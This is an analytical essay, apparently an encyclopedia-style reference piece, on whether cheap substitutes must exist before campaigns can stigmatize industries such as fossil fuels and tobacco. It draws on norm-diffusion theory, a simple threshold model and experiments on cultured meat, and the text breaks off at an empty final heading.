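# Cheap substitutes as a precondition for stigmatizing an industry: fossil fuels, tobacco and frontier AI

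## What it means to stigmatize an industry, and where substitutes come in

Industry stigma is moral disapproval of an industry strong enough that dealing with the industry discredits others. Tobacco is the usual example. Selling cigarettes is legal almost everywhere, but a charity that takes money from a cigarette maker is expected to justify it. Since about 2011, climate activists have tried to stigmatize coal, oil and gas companies in the same way. People who compare such campaigns often say they succeed only when the public has a substitute, such as wind and solar power for coal, or nicotine gum or vapes for cigarettes. A substitute here means something that gives users enough of what the condemned product gave them, at a price they are willing to pay.

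### Stigma and legitimacy

In ancient Greece, a stigma was a burn or scar that marked its bearer as morally inferior and warned others to keep away. Sociologists now use the word for a social mark. In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, Link and Phelan (2001) say that stigma exists when people do five things together: label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, set the labeled group apart, lower its status and discriminate against it. They add that stigmatizing requires power. By that definition, a few thousand activists who despise oil companies cannot stigmatize them unless someone who controls money, permits or honors acts on the label.

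Most research on stigma is about people, but *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) applies the idea to organizations. It defines an organization's stigma as a perception, shared by a group of people who deal with the organization, that it has a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw" that discredits it and erases its individuality. Unlike a reputation, which distinguishes a company from its rivals, a stigma makes people see the company as just another member of a bad category. A whole industry can therefore be stigmatized at once, including a tobacco company with an excellent factory safety record.

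Legitimacy is the closest thing to an opposite of stigma. Devers and colleagues take their definition from the management scholar Mark Suchman: a general perception that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of its society. A company can lack legitimacy without being stigmatized, as a start-up does when nobody has heard of it. An industry that falls into disgrace has therefore both lost legitimacy and acquired a stigma, and a campaign may take away an industry's legitimacy without stigmatizing it.

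Devers and colleagues describe stigma as starting when one customer, supplier or neighbor sees a company violate deeply held values, decides that the act reveals the company's true character, and begins to describe it as a villain. That judgment is more likely when the harm is severe and the company could have avoided it. Observers felt sympathy for the firms with offices in the World Trade Center on September 11, and contempt for Union Carbide after the gas disaster at its plant in Bhopal, India. The label then has to spread until a critical mass of the group accepts it, which happens more readily when members already think alike and the accuser has high standing. Devers and colleagues drew these propositions from earlier research and did not test them on new data. Substitutes matter because an industry that nobody can replace can excuse its harm as unavoidable, and a substitute removes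 that excuse.

Stigma of this kind is often limited to certain groups. Labor advocates called Wal-Mart evil for its treatment of workers, while many shoppers and financial analysts admired it. So a statement that an industry "is stigmatized" means little unless it specifies which groups stigmatize it.

### The product, its users and the firms that sell it

Critics of an industry can target its product, the people who use it or the firms that sell it, and success against one does not guarantee success against the others. Tobacco control has had the most practice in distinguishing these targets. It uses the term "denormalization" for efforts to make smoking, or the tobacco industry, no longer seem normal or acceptable. Tobacco in Australia's *Public attitudes to the tobacco industry* describes the two separately. Smoking went from a common, accepted habit to one that people regard as dirty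 and anti-social. The industry's image also suffered because the public learned how long the companies had lied about what smoking does to health.

Indoor smoking bans and rules that hide cigarettes from view in shops target the product and its use, while campaigns about the companies' lies target the firms. *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention* (Malone, Grundy and Bero, 2012) reviews studies of how such campaigns affect smoking and attitudes. Smokers tend to be stigmatized even when nobody intends it. Some employers refuse to hire them and some insurers charge them more, according to *Stigmatizing attitudes about lung cancer among individuals who smoke cigarettes*, and people with lung cancer are blamed for their illness whether or not they smoked. The Norwegian study *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* cites mainly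 qualitative evidence that denormalization has unintentionally stigmatized people who still smoke, including those who have tried to quit and failed and those who already carried some other stigma.

Activists targeted fossil fuel companies almost from the start. They had little choice, because nearly everyone in a modern society uses fossil fuels daily. Ferns, Lambert and Günther (2021), in *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism*, studied the language of the divestment movement, which urges institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. They found that its members relied heavily on comparisons with apartheid South Africa and tobacco, which cast the activists as moral and the companies as deviant. The movement's central slogan was that if it is wrong to wreck the climate, it is wrong to profit from that wreckage. But stigma meant for companies may also fall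 on miners, rig workers and their communities, some of whom the campaign needs as allies.

The target of stigma affects how much substitutes matter. A commuter who drives to work can condemn an oil company for misleading the public about climate change without much inconsistency. Condemning gasoline is harder for that commuter, and condemning drivers is harder still. If dependence on a product does make people less willing to pass moral judgment, it should protect the product and its users more than the firms.

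### How stigma hurts a firm

Stigma damages an industry mostly through third parties. Scholars use the term "courtesy stigma" for the stigma that spreads to anyone who associates with the stigmatized. Fear of this stigma gives outsiders a reason to avoid the industry even when they have no strong feelings about it.

Investors are the best-known case. Ferns and colleagues report that, by the movement's own count, more than 1,000 institutions with over $14 trillion in assets had committed to divest from fossil fuels by 2020. That figure covers all of the institutions' assets, and the fossil fuel shares they promised to sell were a small part of it. The activists aimed to disgrace the industry rather than bankrupt it.

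Stigma can also put off recruits or keep a firm from meeting them. In 2022 Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, closed its careers service to fossil fuel companies after a student campaign.

Politicians keep their distance from the tobacco industry partly because of a treaty. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Its guidelines describe the conflict between the two as irreconcilable and advise officials to meet tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them. Few other legal industries are subject to international instructions like these.

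Devers and colleagues collect several examples of how business and charitable partners react to stigma. In the 1990s, more than half of the American charities to which Philip Morris offered grants refused them. Clients left the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its failed audits of the energy company Enron because they worried about how their own investors would see them. When some computer makers went bankrupt in the 1980s, suppliers stopped shipping parts, and a few shipped defective ones. Only the Philip Morris case involves a stigmatized industry; the others show the same reaction to individual disgraced firms.

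### How norms spread

A campaign that wants such reactions to last needs a norm behind them, meaning a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought to do. Stigma is one sign that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, observe that breaking a norm brings disapproval or stigma, while following a thoroughly settled one brings no reaction. They also distinguish the norm from the behavior. In the 1990s the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but felt compelled to explain why, which they take as evidence that a norm against mines had emerged. By the same reasoning, an industry can be stigmatized even if its sales don't fall.

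Their account of how norms spread is the usual starting point, and it has three stages. In the first, people with strong convictions and an organization to work through, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote a norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was so shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross and pressed governments to treat the wounded and their doctors as neutral. The promoters win over a few early adopters. Once a critical mass has joined, a "cascade" begins, in which other governments adopt the norm faster and with less pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates.

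The tipping point for an international norm tends to come when about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 to reach 20 countries, then reached about 48 more in the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and by that December, on Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 supported the treaty. It also matters which states join. France and Britain made mines, so their support strengthened a ban much more than support from a country that neither made nor used them. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why it falls where it does.

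Finnemore and Sikkink offer hypotheses about which norms succeed. Governments adopt norms more readily when their legitimacy is shaky and when countries they admire have gone first. A norm is also more likely to succeed if it is clear, if it resembles norms people already accept, or if a war or depression has just discredited the old way of doing things. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well, above all when the causal chain leading to the injury is short. Finnemore and Sikkink use this last point to explain why the campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point, though many of the same people won the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes. They also suggest that norms against smoking gained force once the harm to bystanders became widely known.

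That list does not include substitutes. The omission proves little by itself, because their main cases were women's suffrage and the laws of war, in which ordinary people did not have to give up something they bought every week. The argument for substitutes comes from energy and nicotine, where people would have to give up a regular purchase.

### The argument for needing a substitute

The political scientist Fergus Green gives the clearest statement of this idea in *Structural conditions affecting the spread of AFFNs* (2018), an online supplement to his article on anti-fossil fuel norms (AFFNs), such as a rule against new coal mines. He broadens Finnemore and Sikkink's point about timing by arguing that slow changes in technology and everyday practice, as well as wars and crashes, can open the way for a new norm. From about 1990 to 2013, he argues, those slow changes had not gone far enough.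 Wind and solar power were marginal outside a few countries, governments saw cutting emissions as a costly burden that each would rather leave to the others, and climate diplomacy avoided singling out fossil fuels.

Then renewables became cheap enough to compete in many countries, and Green names three ways in which this helps norms against fossil fuels. The first, which is the claim at issue, is that a world that gives up fossil fuels will need other sources of energy that are "economically and socially acceptable", so the spread of renewables made a phase-down far more viable materially and economically, and therefore politically, especially for coal. Second, as solar panels and wind farms became ordinary sights, doing without coal began to sound like common sense. Third, governments started to see climate policy as an opportunity for growth, which Green credits with helping the 2015 Paris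 climate conference succeed.

Green's claim is milder than the slogan people tend to make of it. He says the world *requires* other energy sources to end fossil fuels, but only that renewables "conduce to" the spread of the norms, and he expects the outcome to depend a good deal on the campaigners' skill. In his history, worry about climate change also helped prompt early support for wind and solar, so the influence may run in both directions.

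The stronger version, that a campaign cannot stigmatize an industry until a substitute exists, can be set out as an argument:

1. People will not condemn an industry whose product they cannot do without.
2. A substitute removes the need for the product.
3. Therefore a campaign to stigmatize the industry needs a substitute.

If people hold back from condemning what they need, and a substitute ends the need, then a substitute removes one obstacle to the campaign. It does not follow that a substitute is a precondition, because something else might remove the same obstacle. People might cut down, learn to live without the product, or discover that they never needed it as much as they thought. The conclusion depends largely on the unstated premise that only a substitute can remove the obstacle.

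Each premise is a claim about how people behave and needs its own test. Coal and cigarettes both lost standing during decades when alternatives were arriving, so the order of events and what people did once they had a choice can show whether substitutes removed the need for these products and whether condemnation came only after substitutes did. Industries and weapons that fell into disgrace without a cheap replacement challenge the other two claims, that people don't condemn what they need and that only a substitute can end the need.

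## What counts as a substitute and what "precondition" could mean

Nobody can test those premises without a definition of "substitute" that rules some things out. Candles can replace electric lamps and bicycles can replace cars, so a determined defender of the claim could find a substitute for nearly any product after the fact. "Precondition" is vague too, as the difference between Green's claim and the slogan shows.

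### Four questions about a substitute

The need that a product meets isn't always the obvious one. In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the philosopher William James (1910), himself a pacifist, asked why pacifists made no converts among people who admired the military. Those people already accepted that war was horrible and expensive. They valued it for the discipline and hardihood it taught, and for the pride of belonging to something that made hard demands. A court that settled every border dispute would not meet those needs. James thought the peace movement would keep failing as long as it offered "no substitute for war's disciplinary function".

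Whether something counts as a substitute also depends on whose need it must meet. In 1968, in passages collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why American cities kept their political machines, the party organizations whose bosses traded favors for votes. The machine gave poor families help in a crisis, businesses political privileges, ambitious people from excluded groups a career, and racketeers protection from the law. A welfare office could replace only the help for poor families. Similarly, a solar farm can supply a coal plant's customers with electricity, but it doesn't automatically give a miner a job or replace a state's coal revenue. An investor, however, can replace a coal company's shares with another company's in an afternoon.

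Regulators usually decide what counts as a substitute by asking what society needs. The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) advise lawmakers on when to keep allowing the most harmful chemicals. The criteria define an acceptable alternative as one that is safer over its whole life cycle and performs well enough for society to accept. The Commission does not consider whether a particular consumer or company thinks it needs the chemical. This approach makes sense for a regulator, but it is a poor guide to how a norm spreads, because the people who have to support the norm judge the alternative based on their own circumstances.

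The difficulty of switching to a substitute depends on more than its price. The test for an alternative under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out most uses of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, is whether it is "technically and economically feasible" as well as acceptable for health and the environment. *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues, 2019) adapted that test to PFASs, a family of more than 4,700 highly persistent synthetic chemicals. One of its cases is firefighting foam. By 2019 a number of airports, oil platforms and fire brigades had switched to foams without PFASs. The American military could not, partly because its technical standard still required fluorinated ingredients. To switch, it would have had to rewrite the standard and convince commanders that the new foam would put out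 a large fuel fire.

Finally, people may refuse a substitute they don't respect. In Merton's account, poor families could get nominally the same aid from the official welfare worker, a distant professional, as from the political machine's local captain, who came as a friend. James similarly complained that the utopias of his day, which promised high wages and short hours, struck anyone with military tastes as "mawkish and dishwatery". He hoped that pride in serving one's community could someday become as demanding as pride in an army.

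### Replacing a product and doing without it

A campaign can also help people stop needing a product. Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution*, distinguish three levels at which to look for an alternative to a hazardous chemical. At the chemical level, a manufacturer looks for another molecule that does the same job. At the end-use level, it looks for a different material, such as a food wrap that stays flexible without added softeners. At the service level, it can ask whether anyone needs the function at all. Soap makers added antimicrobial chemicals to hand soap, for example, although plain soap and water may work about as well in most situations. When the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute studied replacements for the toxic solvents used to degrease metal parts, its options included cutting the metal by a method that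 makes degreasing unnecessary.

The substitutes most similar to a product are often the easiest to adopt, but also the most likely to cause the same harm. Some makers of thermal paper who wanted to avoid bisphenol A, which can mimic estrogen, could switch to bisphenol S, which has a similar structure. Tickner and colleagues warn that bisphenol S may be about as estrogenic. A campaign against the original product would have little reason to recommend such a substitute.

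Cousins and colleagues go further than Tickner and colleagues in separating the two routes. They sort the uses of PFASs into non-essential ones, such as dental floss and ski wax, substitutable ones, such as most firefighting foams, and essential ones, such as certain medical devices. They argue that governments can end the non-essential uses even where nothing else works as well. Their proposal is about what governments should do, and they don't show that the public would accept it.

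Counseling aims to help smokers do without nicotine, while a vape supplies it in another way. Nicotine gum falls in between when a smoker uses it for a few months on the way to quitting. Counting all three as substitutes in a history of tobacco would make the case that stigma requires a substitute look stronger than it is.

### Three readings of "precondition"

On the strict reading, the stigma cannot arise or last without a substitute. The classic version of this idea is what Merton called a basic theorem, that any attempt to abolish a social structure without an adequate alternative for what it did "is doomed to failure". His evidence supported a weaker claim, that drives to clean up city politics were "typically (though not necessarily)" short-lived. Elsewhere he allowed that reformers could get rid of the political machine either by meeting businesses' demands in some other way or by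 eliminating those demands, and the second route requires no substitute.

One clear counterexample would refute the strict reading. It would be an industry that was stigmatized while most of its customers had no affordable alternative that met the same need. Whoever judges the case should decide beforehand what counts as a substitute. Otherwise, a defender of the strict reading can always count a poor alternative, such as candles, as one.

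The enabling reading is that a substitute makes the stigma easier to spread or to turn into law. One exception doesn't refute this claim, just as one lifelong smoker who reaches 95 doesn't refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. Refuting it would take a comparison of places or periods with similar harms and campaigns but different substitutes, showing that the norm spread no faster where the substitute was cheaper or better. According to *Summary of NCA*, a guide to necessary condition analysis, regression suits ordinary causal claims but not pure claims of necessity. A strong correlation between cheap substitutes and stigma would therefore support the enabling reading but leave the strict one largely untested.

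The by-product reading reverses the order, so that the campaign, or the laws it wins, creates the substitute. Cousins and colleagues expect this to happen with PFASs, because identifying the uses that still lack an alternative gives companies a strong incentive to invent one. The reading is wrong for an industry if the substitute was cheap before the campaign began, or if it improved just as quickly where nobody campaigned or legislated.

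Cosmetics show how hard it can be to tell these readings apart. After a Swedish campaign group publicized the PFASs in some products, L'Oréal, H&M and several other brands quickly announced that they would phase them out. Cousins and colleagues infer from the speed that replacements were already available or that the products didn't need PFASs at all. In either case, the campaign doesn't seem to have produced a new technology, but it gave companies a reason to make a change they could have made before.

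The enabling and by-product readings can both be true of one industry, since a campaign may speed up the development of a substitute that then makes the campaign easier. The strict reading is harder to combine with the by-product reading, because if stigma cannot arise without a substitute, it can't be what first produced the substitute.

### Arising, becoming law and lasting

A substitute might matter when the stigma first arises, when it becomes law, or when the law has to last. In Merton's account of political machines, large parts of the American public already regarded the machines as plainly bad, even though there was no alternative to them, but the lack of an alternative caused reforms to fizzle. A political machine isn't an industry, but the case suggests that a substitute could be unnecessary for stigmatizing something and still be important for getting rid of it.

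Legislators can also treat a product's uses differently, which people who condemn a product on moral grounds seldom do. In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to treat a use of an ozone-depleting chemical as essential only if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The rule let governments ban most uses and exempt a few until a replacement existed. The European Commission also considers context, so a chemical that is indispensable in a hospital's surgical lamp may be dispensable in a lamp at home. Such a law needs substitutes only for the uses that a society won't give up.

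Keeping a law in force is a separate problem, because people who still want the product have years to evade the law or lobby for its repeal. Exemptions can also remain after they are no longer needed. The Commission recommends putting time limits on most of them and reviewing them as alternatives improve.

Different evidence would therefore count against the strict reading at each stage. If charities, recruits or politicians shunned an industry before any substitute was available, that would be evidence that stigma can arise without one. A ban passed while demand was high and nothing else met it would be evidence that stigma can become law without a substitute. If the ban held for decades under those conditions, that would be evidence that the law can last without one.

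### A threshold model

A small model makes the role of a substitute easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. An actor, who might be a voter, a company or a government, backs a restriction on a product when

H ≥ (1 − q)V + C

Here H is the weight the actor gives to the harm the restriction would prevent, and V is the product's value to that actor. The replacement share, q, is the fraction of V that the substitute supplies, from 0 to 1. C is the trouble and expense of switching. The right-hand side is the actor's total loss, which is the value the substitute doesn't supply plus C.

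Suppose V is 100. With a weak substitute (q = 0.3) that is expensive to switch to (C = 30), the actor loses 70 in value and 30 in switching costs, so H has to reach 100. With a close substitute (q = 0.9) that is cheap to switch to (C = 5), the actor loses only 10 in value and 5 in switching costs, so an H of 15 is enough. Someone who cares only moderately about the harm would oppose the restriction in the first case and support it in the second.

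The weak substitute in this example is worthless, because an actor who gave up the product and took nothing in its place would also lose 100. A substitute lowers the threshold only when the value it supplies, qV, exceeds the cost of switching to it. This is one reason to doubt campaigners who point to an existing alternative that few people could afford or would enjoy.

Helping people do without the product lowers V rather than raising q. After successful counseling, for example, a former smoker no longer wants cigarettes very much. If V falls from 100 to 20, an H of 20 is enough even with no substitute.

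Each actor has its own numbers, and the four questions about a substitute help to estimate them. V and q depend on which need the product meets and for whom, and C depends on the answer to the cost question. A substitute that people look down on may have a low q even if it works well, because they valued the original partly for how it made them look.

### Goods valued because rivals lack them

Some products are valuable mainly because other people don't have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods. Merton describes a version that the economist Thorstein Veblen noticed among luxury shoppers, who buy expensive things largely because they are expensive. Such a buyer would have no use for an identical handbag at a tenth of the price if everyone knew what it cost.

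Competitive skiing is a more practical example. Most skiers use ordinary hydrocarbon wax, which worked before fluorinated wax existed and still does. Racers preferred fluorinated wax because it glides better. In 2019, Cousins and colleagues classed it as non-essential but reported that European ski teams were still using it. To a racer, a wax that is nearly as fast may be nearly worthless, because the racer still loses. So q may be close to zero even though the substitute does almost everything the product does. With V at 100, a racer won't give up fluorinated wax unilaterally unless H is close to 100.

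A rule that binds every competitor reduces what each one loses by stopping. Suppose 80 of the racer's 100 comes from keeping up with or beating rivals and 20 from the pleasure of skiing faster. If everyone has to stop at once, no one falls behind, and the racer loses only the 20. An H of 20 would then be enough, with no substitute. In 2018 Norway banned fluorinated waxes from national competitions for skiers under 16, which put all the young racers in the same position. But a racer who expects others to cheat still has most of the 100 to lose. Companies and governments that want frontier AI in order to get ahead of competitors may face a similar choice.

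### What the model leaves out

The model treats V and H as fixed, but campaigns try to change them. Publicity about lung cancer raises H. Smoking also becomes less enjoyable when friends object to it, which lowers V even without a substitute such as vaping. Campaigns may also change q and C if they persuade companies to invest in alternatives.

H may also depend on q. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge a harm more severely when an alternative is available. If people do, a substitute would both reduce what an actor gives up and increase the weight the actor gives to the harm. The strict reading could then be true, because people who can't imagine living without a product might hardly let themselves notice its harm, and H would stay near zero until q rose. The model as written rules out the strict reading by assumption, since any actor with an H above 100 supports the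 restriction whatever the substitute, so the model isn't evidence against that reading.

The model covers support for a restriction, which differs from moral disapproval. A commuter who condemns an oil company may still vote against a ban on gasoline. Some people refuse to weigh a serious wrong against convenience at all, and for them the value of V would not matter.

Actors in the model also decide independently and have equal influence. Real governments watch one another, as Finnemore and Sikkink's work on norm cascades shows, and a government may join a ban that it would have rejected if it had decided independently. A coal company with a hundred lobbyists has more influence over a mining law than a household that would save a little money with solar panels.

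## How an available alternative changes moral judgement

A substitute may change how wrong people think a product is, as well as reducing what they lose by giving it up. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra group the ways technology changes morality into three domains. A technology can affect decisions, by adding an option or making one cheaper. It can affect relationships, by creating new ones, changing what people in them expect of each other or shifting power between them. It can also affect perception, by changing the information and mental pictures people use to understand a situation.

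A cheap substitute could change people's perceptions, decisions and relationships. People might admit a harm more easily when the remedy is less painful. Customers would lose the excuse that they had no choice. Critics and customers could fairly demand different things of each other, and some powerful firms would gain a reason to side with the critics.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

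People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the solution. Duke University researchers Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion. The Bangor Daily News column *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) illustrates it with a patient who is more likely to doubt a diagnosis if the cure is grueling than if it is a pill.

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three of them on Republicans' skepticism about environmental science. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific forecast of global warming paired with either government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today (2014), the university's news site, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 55% did when it was the free market.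 The remedy made no difference to Democrats. The fourth study found a similar bias among liberals, who expressed much more concern about violent intruders when told that gun control would reduce such violence than when told it would increase it, according to a Bangor Daily News column.

A substitute sold in shops looks more like the experiment's free-market remedy than its tax, so the experiment gives some reason to think that cheap solar panels would make conservatives readier to admit that burning coal is harmful. But Campbell and Kay varied how well the remedy fit people's politics, not its price or convenience. Someone who dislikes regulation might react to a government order to install solar panels much as they would to a carbon tax, however cheap the panels were.

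The size of the effect is also uncertain. Duke Today reports that Campbell and Kay said larger samples would give a clearer picture. In September 2020, other researchers tried a version of the experiment on 438 Americans, using Covid-19 instead of climate change. Participants watched a one-minute video that emphasized either government regulation or market competition as the way to deal with the pandemic. They then estimated how many Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and how many if they didn't. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video only for the case where people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets did so only for the case where people didn't. A strong and general effect should have shown up in both cases.

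Climate Advocacy Lab, which collects research for American climate campaigners, summarizes two reviews of experiments on climate messages. On average, a message changed the mind of about one person in 43. The summary suggests that free-market policies and conservative messengers may work best on conservatives, which fits solution aversion. But the gap of 33 percentage points among Republicans looks unusually large compared with that average, and news about solar prices is unlikely to have a similar effect.

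### The excuse of necessity

People who accept that a practice does harm may still defend it as unavoidable. The best evidence comes from meat eating. The psychologist Melanie Joy proposed that meat eaters defend their habit as natural, normal and necessary. In *Rationalizing Meat Consumption*, Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015) added "nice" to the list and tested it by asking people for three reasons why it is OK to eat meat. These four defences made up 83% of the reasons given by 176 meat-eating students at the University of Pennsylvania and 91% of those given by 107 American adults recruited online. "Necessary" was the most common in both groups.

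The reasons people give a researcher for eating meat may not be what keeps them eating it. In later studies in the same paper, meat eaters who endorsed the four excuses more strongly felt less guilt about their diet. This could be because the excuses relieve guilt or because people who feel little guilt find the excuses convincing.

The excuse that a practice is necessary depends on whether people believe they can do without it, so the excuse can survive for decades after a substitute seems to have refuted it. Piazza and colleagues note that many people still believe they need meat to get enough protein, although America's main organization of nutritionists has repeatedly said they don't. People have also used the same excuse for practices unrelated to consumption. Opponents of women's suffrage said that keeping women from voting was necessary to prevent "irreparable damage" to the nation.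 They were wrong, and showing this did not require a new invention.

Piazza and colleagues regard "nice" as a much weaker moral defense of eating meat, since it requires weighing the eater's pleasure against the animal's suffering. A product that tasted just like meat and harmed no animals would remove that defense too. Better meat substitutes should therefore make people more critical of animal farming, and several researchers have tested whether they do.

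*The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs* (Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt, 2024) begins with a model of how an available substitute changes moral beliefs. A person learns something about how much animals suffer on factory farms and decides, in effect, how much of it to believe. Believing all of it makes each future meal of meat feel worse, so someone who expects to eat a lot of meat has more reason to play the suffering down. An attractive substitute reduces the amount of meat that person expects to eat, which weakens the motive for self-deception, while a substitute the person would never buy has no effect.

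The researchers then surveyed 6,000 American adults. Most read about a meatball made of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter, while smaller groups read about a plant-based or a conventional meatball. Half of those who read about cultured meat also saw comments from earlier participants who called it "disgusting" and "unnatural". Next came a 90-second undercover video from a large pig farm, which 99.9% of participants watched. Afterward they were asked about their moral concern, how much they would donate to an animal protection group and what they would pay for different kinds of meat.

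Contrary to the model, people who read about cultured meat expressed less moral concern about conventional farming. Freitas-Groff and colleagues suggest a backlash, in which people defend a familiar product more strongly when they feel a new one threatens it. The plant-based meatball did not have this effect. But among those who read about cultured meat, those the researchers had nudged to view it more favorably showed more concern about conventional farming than the rest, as the model predicts. Articles defending cultured meat had no effect, so the difference seems to depend on whether people had read the disgusted comments. A second experiment with 5,175 online workers supported the main results.

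*The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) reports a similar result from a simpler experiment with 1,502 Americans. Each participant read one short article, about cultured meat, a plant-based product that closely imitates meat, simpler plant-based food or the use of mobile phone data to prevent traffic jams. Harris then measured opposition to animal farming on a five-point scale, using questions about support for banning slaughterhouses, factory farms or all animal farming, and about willingness to join a demonstration. The two high-tech articles lowered opposition by 0.17 points, and the one about simpler food had no measurable effect. Possibly readers assumed technology would solve the problem anyway, which would make a ban seem unnecessary. If so, campaigns that advertise a substitute before people can buy it may weaken support for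 a ban.

A French experiment had the opposite result. As Freitas-Groff and colleagues describe it, Espinosa and Treich (2021) told students about a new substitute for foie gras, and the students made fewer arguments in favor of meat. Foie gras may differ from meatballs because many people already feel uneasy about eating it and few eat it often. If so, a substitute may strengthen a moral judgment that has already begun to form but do little where people see nothing wrong.

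People also differ in which substitutes they will accept. In a study described in the University of Edinburgh's *Morals are key to views on lab-grown meat*, people who cared more about purity tended to see cultured meat as unnatural and bad, and caring about harm did not consistently make people like it. Harris found that people who prefer natural things were more opposed to animal farming to begin with. So some of the people most likely to campaign against factory farms may be among the least receptive to cultured meat as a replacement.

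These experiments are better evidence against a simple version of the enabling reading than against the strict one. News of a substitute can reduce condemnation, at least for a few minutes after people read it, and whether people like the substitute matters a good deal. But every participant could already buy beans, tofu or a vegetarian burger. Testing the strict reading would require comparing people who have a substitute for meat with people who have none, and nobody has done that.

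### Criticizing what one depends on

Critics of an industry often hear that they use its products themselves, as Harvard's president told campaigners in 2013 when the university refused to sell its fossil fuel shares. This is a weak reply to the critics' claims, since a smoker who says that cigarettes kill is still right.

The charge of hypocrisy can support a better argument, though. If even people who hate the industry can't live without its product, perhaps nobody can, and it makes no sense to blame people for failing to do the impossible. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it.

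Whether the lack of a substitute is a good objection to a critic depends on what the critic demands, and of whom. Suppose a commuter who lives far from any bus or train says that everyone should stop driving tomorrow. The objection is fair, because neither the commuter nor the neighbors can get to work without a car. It fails if the commuter only asks oil companies to stop misleading the public, because the companies can do that. It also fails if the commuter asks the government to build a railway and phase out gasoline over 20 years. A government can do that, though no single driver can, and the railway would provide the missing substitute.

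By the same principle, a commuter who has no other way to get to work does nothing wrong by driving, and isn't a hypocrite for criticizing oil companies. This partly excuses sellers too, because somebody has to supply gasoline as long as people need it. But an oil company that lobbied against the railway can't use the excuse that its customers have no other way to travel, since it helped to keep them in that position.

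In the strict sense of "can", most drivers can give up their cars if they are willing to move house or change jobs. The dispute is usually about how much it is fair to ask of people. A substitute reduces the sacrifice, so the excuse weakens gradually, as the threshold model would suggest, rather than disappearing when the first electric car goes on sale.

A cheap substitute helps a campaign's argument, but it also makes some campaigners easier to embarrass because it weakens their own excuse for using the product. Once they can afford an electric car that suits their needs, campaigners who buy a new gasoline car because they like the sound of the engine can fairly be accused of hypocrisy, even if the same accusation was unfair ten years earlier.

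Critics who give up a product before there is a good substitute can have some of the same effect as a substitute, because they show that people can live without the product. Piazza and colleagues discuss research in which even meat eaters rated people who reject meat as more virtuous. They also say that meat eaters sometimes become defensive around vegetarians, whose example raises the question "If we can do it, why don't you?" That question has force only because vegetarians have shown that giving up meat is possible. But their example seems to produce resentment as well as respect, and this research doesn't show whether critics who abstain persuade more people than critics who don't.

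### Baptists and bootleggers

A substitute can also bring in allies who don't care about the moral question. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern after the Baptists and bootleggers who supported bans on alcohol sales in the United States. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers wanted to get rid of their legal competitors. Similarly, a company that makes wind turbines gains from a ban on new coal plants whether or not its owners worry about the climate, and so do its workers and the towns where they live.

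*What Drives Norm Success* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) describes two ways a norm can gain support by solving some other problem. In the "Baptists-and-bootleggers" pathway, groups with different goals back the same policy. In the "cobenefits" pathway, one person has both goals. An investor who wants to make money and do good might sell oil shares because they look risky and the industry harms the climate, although neither reason alone would have been enough.

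The idea was tested on two campaigns. The campaign to end government subsidies for fossil fuels began in the 1980s with a purely economic argument about public finances, and at first few governments acted on it. From the late 1990s environmental groups added their own argument, and the two together did better than the economic one alone. The divestment campaign developed in the opposite order. It started with a moral argument and struggled at first because there was little evidence that selling fossil fuel shares improved returns, at least in the short term. More recently a growing group of investors has come to see those shares as a financial risk.

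This is evidence that moral campaigns benefit from allies with other motives, but the other motive doesn't depend wholly on a substitute in either case. Finance ministries would have wanted to balance their budgets even without wind turbines. A substitute is only one way to gain such allies, which counts against treating it as a strict precondition. The evidence is also fairly thin. Blondeel and colleagues call their work a "plausibility probe", chose two campaigns that suit a market economy and say that studies like theirs can't measure how much each pathway contributes.

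Allies of this kind are probably more useful for passing laws than for spreading disapproval. A turbine company's lobbyist can help win votes for a coal ban without persuading anyone that coal is wrong, and relying on such lobbyists makes it easier for opponents to say the campaign is about money. The old industry can also attack the substitute. Freitas-Groff and colleagues expect that if cultured meat became widely available, meat producers would encourage people to reject it, much as the comments in their experiment did.

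### Attitudes in surveys and stigma on firms

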